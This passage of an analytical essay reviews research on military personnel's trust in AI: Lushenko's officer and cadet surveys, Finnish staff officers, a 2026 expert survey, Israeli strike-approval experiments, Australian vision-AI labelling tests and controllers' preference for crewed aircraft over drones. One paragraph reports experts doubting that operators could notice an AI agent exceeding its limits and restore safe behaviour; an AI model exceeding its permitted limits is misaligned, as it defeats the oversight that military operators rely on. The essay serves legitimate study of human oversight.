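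Lushenko supports the wider reading by arguing that senior officers must connect tactical operations to strategic aims, so they may judge AI by much the same considerations at every level of war. This is plausible for considerations such as civilian deaths and human control, but less so for precision. Testers can count how often a program mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, but they can hardly count how often advice to escalate was right. Lushenko suggests that researchers who doubt his reading could add scenarios about deterring an enemy or ending a war. Without such scenarios, researchers can only infer what these officers think of a machine that gives strategic advice.

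### Support without trust

In his other experiment, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko varied the level of decision directly. He assigned officers to five groups. Four read about AI used for either tactical decisions (on the battlefield) or strategic ones (about the conduct of the war), under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, the baseline group, read about the technology without these details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

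Each of the four combinations has a nickname:

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | Centaur | Minotaur |
| Strategic decisions | Mosaic | Singleton |

Humans direct machines in centaur warfare, while machines direct soldiers in minotaur warfare. The names refer to which part of the creature is the head: a centaur has a human head on a horse's body, and a minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body. In singleton warfare, machines would shape a country's whole war effort.

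Officers trusted the singleton least. Their trust was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group, compared with 10.5% lower for mosaic warfare, in which people oversee the strategic AI. Human oversight was thus associated with a smaller loss of trust. In a second analysis, only the singleton's effect was statistically significant.

Officers' support for the singleton was 18.3% lower than the baseline, much like their trust. But of the four types of warfare, they supported the minotaur most, even though it puts a machine in charge of soldiers, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox".

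He thinks this is because officers expect tactical AI to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which their leaders consider vital against a strong enemy. They may therefore feel obliged to endorse a kind of warfare that goes against their own preferences. In a podcast (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*), he said more bluntly that the military had "enculturated" senior officers to support capabilities they do not trust.

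A less troubling possibility is that officers reasonably want the army to acquire systems they do not yet trust, because waiting may leave the army behind and because soldiers learn what a system can do only by working with it. The two ratings cannot show whether an officer felt pressure or reasoned this way. Either way, an army that mistakes support for trust could buy equipment that its officers then hesitate to use.

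Officers trusted such technology more if they thought the United States had a moral duty to use it abroad, or that rivals' adoption of it left the country no choice. More educated officers trusted it less. Lushenko takes this to mean that greater knowledge raises questions about AI's merits and limits. That may be true, but education does not directly measure knowledge of AI, and it may correlate with rank, age or type of career.

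Officers may, as claimed, judge AI by the same considerations at every level of war, but the experiment suggests that the level of decision still affects their conclusions, at least when machines do the overseeing.

### Cadets accept more mistakes

In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the nine-feature experiment with nearly 500 cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. The cadets gave over 4,000 ratings. According to his Modern War Institute article, they trusted AI-enabled technologies more than the war-college officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate technologies, especially those that contributed most to the mission.

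This could be a reasonable tradeoff, since a reconnaissance system that finds most enemy guns but sometimes mistakes a tractor for one may be worth having if somebody checks before firing. But an officer who has seen the results of a mistaken strike may worry more about misidentification than a student who has only read about one. The surveys don't show whether that experience or age explains the difference, since the officers were both older and more experienced than the students.

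*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow, questions the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. Lushenko later said that the cadets did not endorse handing decisions over to machines entirely. They also distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and wanted its use to comply with domestic and international law. On the podcast, Lushenko added that cadets "can be trained" to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions.

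If so, training can produce trust that may not be well founded. Sparrow made this point on the same podcast, saying that people who grow up with a technology may come to understand it better than their elders, or may stop noticing what was wrong with it. Adam Henschke, another philosopher, distinguished how much people trust a system from how much trust it deserves. The cadets' higher ratings show only how much they trust the technology. In the identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets did show better calibrated trust than the public, but the researchers could check their choices against correct answers, which did not exist for ratings of Lushenko's hypothetical technologies.

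### British and Finnish officers

There is less evidence from other armed forces. Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers on two command courses at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. According to Lushenko's summary, these officers also judged tactical, operational and strategic uses of AI by a defined set of considerations, largely the same as his. The two sets overlap in which features matter, but this does not show that British officers would rank them in the same order or react to them as strongly.

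Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* provides more detailed evidence, from surveys of students on Finland's general staff officer course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents, 69% of those invited, came from every branch of the defence forces and from the Border Guard. They rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5, and about two-thirds also explained their answers. The questions assumed that the law posed no obstacle and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. These assumptions removed two easy reasons to object, so the remaining doubts mostly concerned the technology itself and who should answer for life-and-death decisions.

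Officers responded to a statement that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined, limited operations and give orders to soldiers. Many objected that a human must decide on lethal force and remain responsible for it. Others thought a machine could issue an order just as well as a person when there was practically no alternative, or that it could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Several found the word "limited" too vague.

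Another statement was that AI should be restricted to routine data collection and monitoring. Several officers thought this would deliberately weaken their own forces, and preferred to set limits case by case, according to reliability, security and usability. Opinion shifted markedly in the autumn of 2025, when most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible. Officers argued that restrictions would only give an adversary the advantage.

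The third statement came closest to trust in the strict sense, because it was about reliance: "I could directly rely on the common operational picture generated by an AI system". A common operational picture is the shared map of forces and events that commanders use to make decisions. Many officers said they would rely on it only if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Others said they might trust it later, but not yet.

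Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly support AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stays "on the loop". Some officers wanted more than this supervision, commenting that a person should always have the last word.

The Finns and the Americans both mention rivals' use of AI as a reason to adopt it, while Lushenko found that trust did not depend on which other country had the technology. These findings are compatible, since an officer may think that Finland must have a system because Russia has one, without thinking that Russia's choice makes the system any more reliable. Support would then exceed trust, as it does in the minotaur results.

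### Preferred uses and red lines in 2026

Most of these surveys date from 2023, before recent advances in AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of a broader group of experts. It covered 111 American national-security practitioners between April and July 2026, including retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials. Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in AI policy.

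Respondents answered separate questions about opportunities and red lines for military AI, but did not rate their trust in it. When asked where AI offers the armed forces the greatest opportunities, 73% chose cyber defence and 61% chose intelligence analysis and the prediction of threats. Only 2% saw no significant opportunities. On red lines, 56% would prohibit lethal autonomy without human authorisation, 70% would forbid AI to start military actions that could escalate into conflict between states, and 96% would forbid it to decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

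These answers fit Lushenko's findings about how AI's purpose affects trust, in that experts welcome AI for gathering and analysing information and become wary as it gets closer to killing. But 44% did not choose autonomous lethal force as a red line. Some may have been thinking of defensive guns like the Phalanx, which must fire too quickly for a person to approve every shot. Others may have objected to a blanket rule, but a list of red lines does not show which reason each person had.

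The survey also casts some doubt on human oversight as a remedy. Respondents ranked decision cycles too fast for human command as the greatest risk of military AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked whether operators could notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. 26% of respondents thought this would be difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was set up. Experts can want a person in charge and also doubt that the person will manage it. Those who do would have reason to prefer slower systems, or to keep AI out of some tasks altogether.

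### Accuracy without a human comparison

No published survey of officers or other security experts appears to have told them that an automated system makes fewer errors than people and then asked which they would prefer for different missions. Lushenko's nine-feature experiment and its repeat among cadets come closest. Both described the technology's precision as moderate, substantial or maximum, without comparing it with human precision. His experiment with centaurs and minotaurs varied the level of decision and the oversight. The Finnish statements and the questions about opportunities and red lines did not specify error rates.

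Researchers have tested how information about errors affects the views of the public, rather than those of officers. In Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?*, as Lushenko summarises it, the risk of misidentifying targets reduced Americans' approval of autonomous weapons more than any other concern. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* examines the same risk in a survey experiment across several countries. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied the level of autonomy and measured the American public's support, trust and blame. None of these samples can represent officers, who know more about how targeting goes wrong and may be held responsible when it does.

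Lushenko's figures cannot show algorithm aversion because they include no human benchmark. One officer who reads "substantial precision" may imagine that analysts do better, while another imagines that they do much worse, and both could give the same rating for opposite reasons. Officers who gave such a technology a score of .62 might give a human team with an identical record a lower one.

Some of the Finnish officers made the missing comparison between AI and humans themselves. They wrote that AI makes fewer mistakes than a single human, or that its operational picture is often better than one made by people. Officers also repeatedly wrote that they wanted a human to help interpret that picture. Of the answers in these surveys, these come closest to showing experts who prefer human judgement while accepting that the machine is more accurate. They still do not show aversion, because the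 officers wanted a person as well as the machine.

An experiment could settle more of this at modest cost. Researchers could tell one group of officers that a program misidentifies 4 in 100 targets of a certain kind and a team of analysts misidentifies 8 in 100, then ask which should identify targets for a strike, for an intelligence report and for the defence of a base. A second group would get the same figures for two teams of analysts. The researchers would also have to ask whether officers believed the figures, since many would suspect that the program's trials had been too easy. If officers in both groups believed the figures, but the second group chose the more accurate team while the first rejected the equally accurate program, officers would need to justify the difference.

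## Strike recommendations that put civilians at risk

Two experiments with Israeli military personnel included the human comparison that Lushenko's surveys lacked. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2,015 participants judged proposed strikes. The researchers closely replicated the display and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They varied whether the information about a target came from the software or from human intelligence officers. They also varied the expected collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property from an attack on a military target.

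Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He adds that they found no evidence of automation bias. This surprised many people, because those who write about the law and ethics of targeting software often assume that officers will approve whatever the software recommends.

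The researchers' project description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, gives reasons to expect either result. Officers might defer to software because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human judgement because software has limits and it is unclear who is responsible for its errors.

### Distrust of software or reluctance to strike

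A commander who rejects a recommendation to bomb a crowded street may distrust the software or may simply not want to kill the people in the street. A study that only showed officers the software's recommendations could not tell these motives apart. The comparison with human advice about the same kind of strike can, as some invented approval rates show:

| Expected collateral damage | Human analysts' strikes approved | Software's strikes approved | Gap |
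|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
| High | 60% | 43% | 17 points |

As the expected damage rises, approval falls by 51 percentage points for strikes recommended by the software and by 37 points for those recommended by analysts. Most of the drop for the software is therefore reluctance to harm civilians rather than distrust of software, and only the remaining 14 points depend on who gave the advice.

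The Israeli experiments found a gap of this kind, so reluctance to strike cannot be the whole explanation. It is harder to interpret why the gap widens as the danger to civilians grows. In the invented table, the odds of approval are about twice as high for the analysts as for the software in both rows (roughly 32 to 1 versus 16 to 1, then 1.5 to 1 versus 0.75 to 1). The gap in the first row is small mainly because almost everyone approves those strikes. A constant dislike of software could therefore look like one that grows with the danger to civilians. To rule this out, researchers need low-damage strikes that a fair number of people reject.

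The experiments compared two sources of advice, so the absence of automation bias means only that people did not favour the machine over the analyst. That comparison alone could not show whether people approved too many strikes from both. In the table, officers accept 94% of the software's low-damage recommendations. If a fifth of those recommendations were wrong, the officers would be following a lot of bad advice while still preferring the analysts.

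### Is the preference a mistake?

*Black Box Warfare* calls the gap algorithmic aversion, but the name fits only if the software's advice was at least as good as the analysts'. Two recommendations can contain the same facts and still deserve different amounts of trust. An officer may reasonably assume that an analyst who recommends a strike has looked for signs of a family in the building and would have mentioned any doubts, but the officer may have no such assurance about the software.

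Antoniou (2025), in the non-military paper *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons people reject algorithms. They may believe algorithms are less capable, or they may dislike choosing an algorithm however capable it is. Successful trials should change the belief but might not reduce the dislike.

Experts may have good reason to prefer human judgement more strongly when expected collateral damage is high, because such strikes often take place in crowded areas, where software may perform worse. The greater harm from a mistake does not alone justify the stronger preference, because an analyst's mistake would be just as harmful.

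Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary of the paper in the comments on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. According to the same summary, people who knew more about technology differed in how certain they felt about their decisions.

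These traits are different from trust in software. A vengeful officer might approve more strikes than a calmer colleague on both human and automated recommendations, yet show the same gap between the two. If he approves nearly everything, he might even appear to have no algorithm aversion. His general willingness to strike could matter more to civilians than his opinion of machines.

### What explanations changed

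The researchers also tested "explainable AI", which gives users some of the reasons or evidence behind a program's output. According to the same reader, both experiments compared software with human analysts, and the second showed participants three pieces of source data. *Black Box Warfare* says only that this extra detail reduced the preference for human advice, while Shereshevsky says it "eliminated" the gap. Both may be fair, since a gap can become too small for an experiment to detect without disappearing.

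This result suggests that much of the preference came from beliefs about the advice rather than dislike of machines. A list of three facts could reassure someone who worries that the advice has no solid basis, but it gives someone who objects to taking advice from a machine little reason to stop objecting. Participants may instead have used the facts to judge the target for themselves and no longer cared who had supplied them. In both cases, designers could address the reluctance.

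But a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. The gap could shrink because people approve more of the software's strikes or fewer of the analysts', which would have opposite consequences for civilians. The reader's summary describes the first case, in which people generally trusted the software more once they could see its inputs. Whether that is good depends on which additional strikes they approve.

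Suppose that 80 of the software's 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. Officers who see no explanations approve 60% of each kind, which produces 48 justified strikes and 12 mistaken ones. Explanations might then have either of these effects:

| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
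| Explanation that only persuades | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 68 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 74 |

Acceptance rises by almost the same amount in the last two rows, but the officers make three more mistaken strikes in one case and half as many as before in the other. An army that measured only how often its officers accepted recommendations would hardly notice this difference.

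*Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's advice. This is encouraging, because people who think about a recommendation are more likely to catch a mistake, but it doesn't show that participants approved fewer wrong strikes. To show that, researchers would need to mix right and wrong recommendations and test whether explanations helped people tell them apart.

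Another commenter on Schneier's blog points out that officers may see some inputs without knowing what the system has left out. The commander with the doubtful building might be shown that radio traffic comes from it, that military vehicles have stopped outside and that a known officer has visited. All three facts could be true, and the display could still omit the children's clothes on the roof. The commander would then feel better informed and be more likely to order a strike that kills the family.

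Showing the source data also doesn't reveal how the software weighed it. If the software relied almost entirely on the vehicles, a commander who finds the radio traffic convincing might overlook that the vehicles belong to a garage next door. The commander can ask a human analyst which evidence mattered most, although people are not always right about their own reasons.

### The Australian labelling experiments

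It is easier to test whether advice improves decisions when each case has a correct answer. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes such a test for the Australian Army. The test concerned vision AI, software that detects people and objects in a camera feed and labels them on the screen.

The researchers ran two rounds of experiments in August and September 2024, with 54 and then 27 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner who controlled a weapon remotely, 500 metres from a group of friendly soldiers. In each video clip, which lasted about 20 seconds, an unknown person approached or walked past the soldiers. The cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse or let the clip finish. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the orders allowed the cadet to fire only after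 positively identifying hostile intent.

In one set of clips, the person produced a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman produced a gun or a phone. The people with a rifle or gun behaved with clear hostility, and the correct decision was to shoot them and spare the others. Every cadet saw 12 clips in random order. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had incorrect labels and a third had none. The researchers made the labels themselves to imitate Athena AI, a commercial system.

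The labels made no significant difference in either round. After the first, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the second.

| Labels on screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these percentages to the clips with the rifle and camera, but the percentages match the totals for both sets of clips combined. In the blurred footage, cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, almost certainly by chance.

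The experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect. In the clear footage, cadets made the right choice 2.7 percentage points more often with correct labels than with incorrect ones. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points worse to 11 points better. For the blurred footage, the interval runs from about 15 points worse to 10 points better. Labels that prevented one wrong shooting in twenty would be well worth having, and these experiments could easily have failed to detect that benefit.

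### Why the labels did not help

Cadets often made the wrong decision when a person held a camera. The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets seem to have mistaken it for a weapon. In the researchers' statistical model of the clear footage, cadets who saw incorrect labels made the right decision 94% of the time when a person in uniform held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the person held the camera. In the blurred footage, the figure for the camera was 20%.

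Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They say that in the clear footage cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. This does not fit the results for the camera, and the percentages make more sense as the accuracy of the cadets' decisions. When cadets held fire they were nearly always right, but almost a third of their shots hit someone who was unarmed. Together with the overall success rate, these figures imply that cadets shot the person in about 40% of the clips in which nobody was armed, rising to about half in the blurred footage.

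If this is right, the main ethical problem in the experiment was that the cadets shot too readily, and a correct label on the camera was the help they needed. The researchers' model estimated the average effect of the labels within each set of clips, but did not test separately whether correct labels helped with the camera, where a benefit was most likely.

The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels. Half of the labels they saw were wrong, so the labels were no better than a coin toss for judging whether a person was armed. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Dietvorst and his colleagues found a similar loss of confidence, but their participants abandoned a model that outperformed the human forecaster. The cadets were right to distrust the software, although one mistake was little evidence that it was unreliable.

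The researchers suggest making the labels right 80% of the time in future experiments. That would be a much better test of aversion, because a cadet who followed such labels would do far better with the camera than most cadets did by trusting their own eyes, and a cadet who ignored them would do worse.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer two other explanations. The briefing had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, so some may have disregarded them from the start. People also tend to trust what they can see for themselves over information from an unfamiliar source. The second explanation would apply less to the Israeli participants, who judged reports about a target rather than watching someone walk out of a cabin.

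Trusting one's own eyes is sensible only if one knows when they are unreliable, and the cadets did not seem to know. They were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and a gunner who feels sure that a camera is a rifle will see no reason to consult a label. The cadets were more confident when the footage was blurred than when it was clear, but the two rounds had different participants, so the blurring may not have caused the increase.

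Cadets felt that the labels had some effect on their decisions. In the clear footage, 29.1% of answers about correct labels described a positive effect on the decision, and this rose to 37.7% in the blurred footage. About a fifth of answers about incorrect labels were also positive in each round. The researchers think cadets liked labels that agreed with what they already believed. Such labels could make a mistaken gunner more comfortable without changing the decision, so user satisfaction would be a poor measure of whether the software protects civilians.

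In this study, "ethical" also means only following the law and the rules of engagement in a case where the answer depends on what someone is holding. The cadets did not have to decide how many bystander deaths a military target would justify, which is the harder question in the Israeli strikes. Even if software identified every object correctly, that question could still be left to the commander.

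### From an experiment to a wartime headquarters

Kahn and colleagues note that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. Participants in the existing studies knew that nobody would die. The Israeli replica had a realistic screen, but it could not reproduce the pressure of a superior who wants more targets by midnight, or the knowledge that an enemy battery will fire again if the commander waits. Some of the Australian cadets found even their 20-second clips too slow to feel urgent.

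Real pressure could change the results in either direction. Tired officers with a long queue of recommendations may check less and approve more, whatever they think of software when rested. The disputed reports of hasty approvals with Israel's Lavender system would be an example. But officers who will have to live with the deaths, or explain them to an investigator, may be more cautious than survey participants. Participants may also try to look careful because they know researchers are watching.

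Anger is another difference between a survey and combat. If more vengeful respondents approve more strikes in a survey, vengefulness may matter more among officers who have just lost friends. They might still prefer human analysts but approve software-recommended strikes that they would have rejected a month earlier. The survey could then accurately reflect whose advice they prefer but be a poor guide to how many strikes they approve.

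The number of recommendations may matter even more. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 60% of the analysts' targets and only 43% of the software's, as in the invented figures for high collateral damage, they would approve 60 strikes a year from the analysts and about 7,850 from the software. Civilians would be in far more danger with the software, despite the officers' aversion to it.

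All of those strikes might be lawful. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but they do not limit the total number of attacks. Armies have often attacked less than the law allowed because they could not find or strike every lawful target. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany fear that software will remove this practical limit. One of their proposals is to presume a strike unlawful if it relies on such software and its civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets.

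Shereshevsky acknowledges that a high-value target would be hard to define, and that stricter limits could encourage an enemy to place more of its forces among civilians. His argument about scale is theoretical, unlike his experimental findings. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software, or would attack as many targets as their analysts could find.

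## Close air support and the safety of one's own troops

The Israeli participants judged strikes that endangered other people. In close air support, where aircraft attack enemies near friendly ground troops, a mistake can also kill the person who asked for the strike. That person is usually a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who accompanies the troops and has the authority to call in strikes for their commander. Joint fires observers report details of the target to controllers but have no authority to control a strike.

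The controller has to make sure that the aircrew know where the enemy and the friendly troops are, and that the aircraft's sensors and weapons can separate the two. On 9 June 2014, an air strike in eastern Afghanistan killed five American soldiers and one Afghan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor communications JTACs mistake led to friendly fire deaths* summarises the official investigation, which found that the ground forces had miscommunicated and that the controller was mistaken about the targeting capability of the B-1B bomber.

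### Which aircraft the controllers preferred

Between 2014 and early 2015, the security scholars Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed and interviewed about 450 controllers and observers from all the US services, asking whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or an armed drone overhead. Their article, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, appeared in Security Studies in 2019.

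Human pilots flew these drones remotely, so the study bears on autonomous weapons only by analogy. A controller who called in a Reaper, the main armed drone of the time, spoke by radio to a person who aimed and fired. If controllers were wary of this arrangement, they might be even warier of a weapon with no human operator, but the survey didn't include that question.

In *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (2016), Schneider and Macdonald describe finding participants by visiting bases across the country, contacting veterans' groups and controllers' social media sites, and surveying members of the special operations community. They also used snowball sampling, in which participants refer researchers to others they know. Their scenarios varied the risk to the aircrew, ground troops, the mission and civilians.

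The preference for crewed aircraft was strongest when friendly troops were in danger. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes Schneider and Macdonald's 2017 Foreign Affairs article, which reports that almost 90% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes a figure of 63% for when the risk was high for both the aircrew and the ground troops. The difference suggests that some controllers would rather not send a pilot into danger, although the scenarios may have differed in other ways. The other 37% includes respondents who had no preference as well as those who chose the drone.

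Part of this may have been affection for one aircraft. More than 100 respondents wrote in the name of a particular model without being asked. Of these write-ins, 48% named the A-10, a slow, low-flying attack aircraft with a powerful gun that the Air Force wanted to retire, 13% named the AC-130 gunship, and only 9% named the F-16 fighter. A controller who wanted the A-10's gun had to choose a crewed aircraft, regardless of his opinion of remote pilots.

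Schneider and Macdonald tried to separate the effect of the pilot from that of the aircraft. In interviews, they asked controllers whether they would prefer ten remotely piloted A-10s or one A-10 with a pilot on board, and the controllers chose the one with the pilot. The gun and the airframe were the same, so they can't explain the preference. Askonas and Howard reply that a cavalryman in 1913 might have preferred one horse to ten horseless carriages. The objection is fair because no controller had worked with a remotely piloted A-10, and many may have pictured one with the poor cameras and radios of the drones they knew.

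### Confidence, trust and shared danger

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence in a drone from trust, by which they mean willingness to use it for a mission. A controller might be confident that a Reaper would hit the right wall and still prefer a crewed aircraft when his own platoon was behind the next wall.

The researchers could not find the level of confidence at which trust begins, and they suggest this may be because confidence in drones was not yet high enough. If many controllers simply doubted that drones could do the job, the survey is weaker evidence of a separate reluctance to trust them.

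The controllers said they wanted a "warm fuzzy", meaning reassurance about the pilot. They wanted pilots with "skin in the game", who flew low enough to be in danger themselves. Two veterans made the same point in an article excerpted in MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014), writing that they had come to appreciate drone teams but "never once prayed that they be brave".

Askonas and Howard, the latter of whom had been a controller in Iraq, argue that pilots give better support when they are not in danger themselves, because a remote pilot can ignore threats to the aircraft. They cite one of the survey's own interviewees, who said that frightened aircrews "won't come". They note that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down a single fixed-wing aircraft on close air support, so the controllers had almost certainly never seen a pilot face the danger they were judging.

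Other controllers cared more about a pilot's training. One wanted an A-10 pilot "trained just for CAS" (close air support) and said that the person in the seat mattered more than the aircraft. A remote pilot could have this training, but most had far less than fighter pilots. Anderson and colleagues, whose nine-member team included senior Predator and Reaper pilots, report that since 2001 Air Force Predators had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighters received. A controller who knew this had a good reason to prefer the fighter.

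### Whether experience changed the preference

Askonas and Howard attribute the survey's results mainly to controllers' unfamiliarity with armed drones. Outside special operations, they say, there were too few armed drones for most controllers to have worked with one before about 2010, and the Marines still had none of their own in 2018. On this view, the preference would fade as controllers used drones more.

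Macdonald and Schneider tested this with the data they had. On average, respondents had used drones for only 20% of the strikes they had controlled. They had met the drone crew in person beforehand 6% of the time and had spoken to them by phone 13% of the time. For crewed aircraft, the figures were 12% and 30%.

| Experience | Difference in preference |
|---|---|
| Served in Iraq or Afghanistan | Not significant |
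| Had controlled an armed drone in combat | Not significant |
| Above-average share of drone missions | Slightly more preferred drones (p = .308) |
| Above-average contact with drone crews | The share preferring drones doubled (p = .1146) |

If experience with drone missions had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 31% of the time (p ≈ 0.31). If contact with crews had no effect, chance would do so about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11), which narrowly misses even the lenient 10% significance threshold that Lushenko used with his war-college officers.

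These tests could have missed a real effect of experience, because few respondents had much experience with drones. The doubling may also have been a small increase in absolute terms. If 5% of the respondents with little contact preferred drones, doubling would raise the share to 10%, and the rest would still prefer a crewed aircraft or have no preference.

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because controllers who already liked drones may have sought out drone crews. Observers complicate the interpretation further. Anderson and colleagues point out that observers cannot control strikes, so a question about what share of their strikes involved drones hardly applies to them.

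Macdonald and Schneider conclude that the preference was strong and widespread but could change. They suggest better sensors, more joint training, and stationing drone pilots closer to the battlefield. These are sensible things to try, though the tests only weakly support each of them.

### The friendly-fire record

Controllers who feared friendly fire from drones had little historical evidence to support that fear. Askonas and Howard count one documented case in which a drone hit American troops in Iraq or Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. They attribute the difference to the drones' long flights, which give crews time to study the ground, and to the extra people who can check a strike. But at least four groups took part in approving the drone strike that hit American troops, so extra checkers do not always catch a mistake.

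They admit that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) estimates that Predators and Reapers released about 13% of the weapons that US Air Force aircraft used over Syria and Afghanistan in 2015 and 2016. If that share had applied throughout both wars and every weapon had carried the same risk, two dozen friendly-fire incidents with crewed aircraft would imply three or four with drones. The probability of seeing one or none by chance would then be about one in eight.

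The true number of crewed incidents may be higher than two dozen, which would favour the drones. But drones probably accounted for a smaller share of weapons in the early years, which would count against them. A bigger problem is that the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions. If controllers kept drones away from the most dangerous strikes, as the survey suggests they would have wanted to, drones would have a better safety record even if they were no safer.

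### The demand for drones in Raqqa

Anderson and colleagues think that controllers' actions in combat refute their survey answers. During the battle to retake Raqqa from Islamic State, a unit commander described endless demand for close air support from Predators and Reapers while other aircraft were available. In Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", or close enough to put friendly forces at significant risk of injury. Some strikes landed within 25 metres of those forces.

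The weapons explain much of this demand. The smallest guided bombs that fighters typically carry can kill friendly troops nearby even when they hit the enemy exactly. The Reaper's Hellfire missile has a much smaller warhead, and the aircraft can circle for hours until the crew has a clear shot. Anderson and colleagues would trust a fighter to destroy a building and a Reaper to hit one man in an alley.

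Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use a drone, but their survey measured whether people would rather have a crewed aircraft. By their definition, the controllers in Raqqa and Sirte trusted drones. A controller can prefer the A-10 in general and still ask for a Reaper when a bomb would kill his own troops. The survey and the combat record are therefore easier to reconcile than either team suggests.

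Drones are also in demand partly for their cameras. According to Anderson and colleagues, Predators and Reapers flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the Middle East but carried out only about 7% of its strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. They helped to find or attack the target in 81% of strikes. The Center for the Study of the Drone reports a similar pattern for Britain, whose Reapers struck on 16% of their missions over Iraq and Syria, compared with about 40% for its crewed jets.

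None of these figures shows which aircraft a controller would have picked if both had been overhead and suited to the target. Records of requests made in that situation would be much better evidence than a hypothetical scenario or a count of missiles. The records would also need to show whose troops were in danger, because the ground troops in Raqqa were allied forces, and a controller might choose differently for his own unit.

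### Would troops learn to trust drones?

CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) argues that troops will learn to trust drones, and that better drones can resolve many of the controllers' concerns. It accepts that drones at the time had a serious weakness. Their pilots saw the battlefield as if through a "soda straw", in sharp detail but without the wider view from a cockpit, and there was no easy way to send them enough data to make up for it.

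If so, some of the preference for crewed aircraft was sound judgement about a real limitation. Askonas and Howard are more favourable to the drones, saying that long flights give their crews a better understanding of the battlefield than an F-16 or A-10 crew can easily get. Both claims may be true, since a drone crew sees less at once than a pilot overhead but may learn who lives on a street by watching it all afternoon.

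Macdonald and Schneider replied to Askonas and Howard that they had studied why controllers held these views, not whether the views were correct. They denied recommending that pilots risk their lives merely to reassure troops. They also said that their data reflected only 2014 and early 2015, and accepted that the passage of time might explain why their critics had seen something different.

Anderson and colleagues also objected that snowball sampling can produce groups of friends who think alike, that about half of the Marine controllers were themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft, and that the researchers compared averages without adjusting for such differences. These are good reasons not to treat "almost 90%" as an accurate figure for all controllers, but weaker reasons to doubt that most controllers preferred crewed aircraft at the time. Anderson and colleagues accept that the people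 in the sample did.

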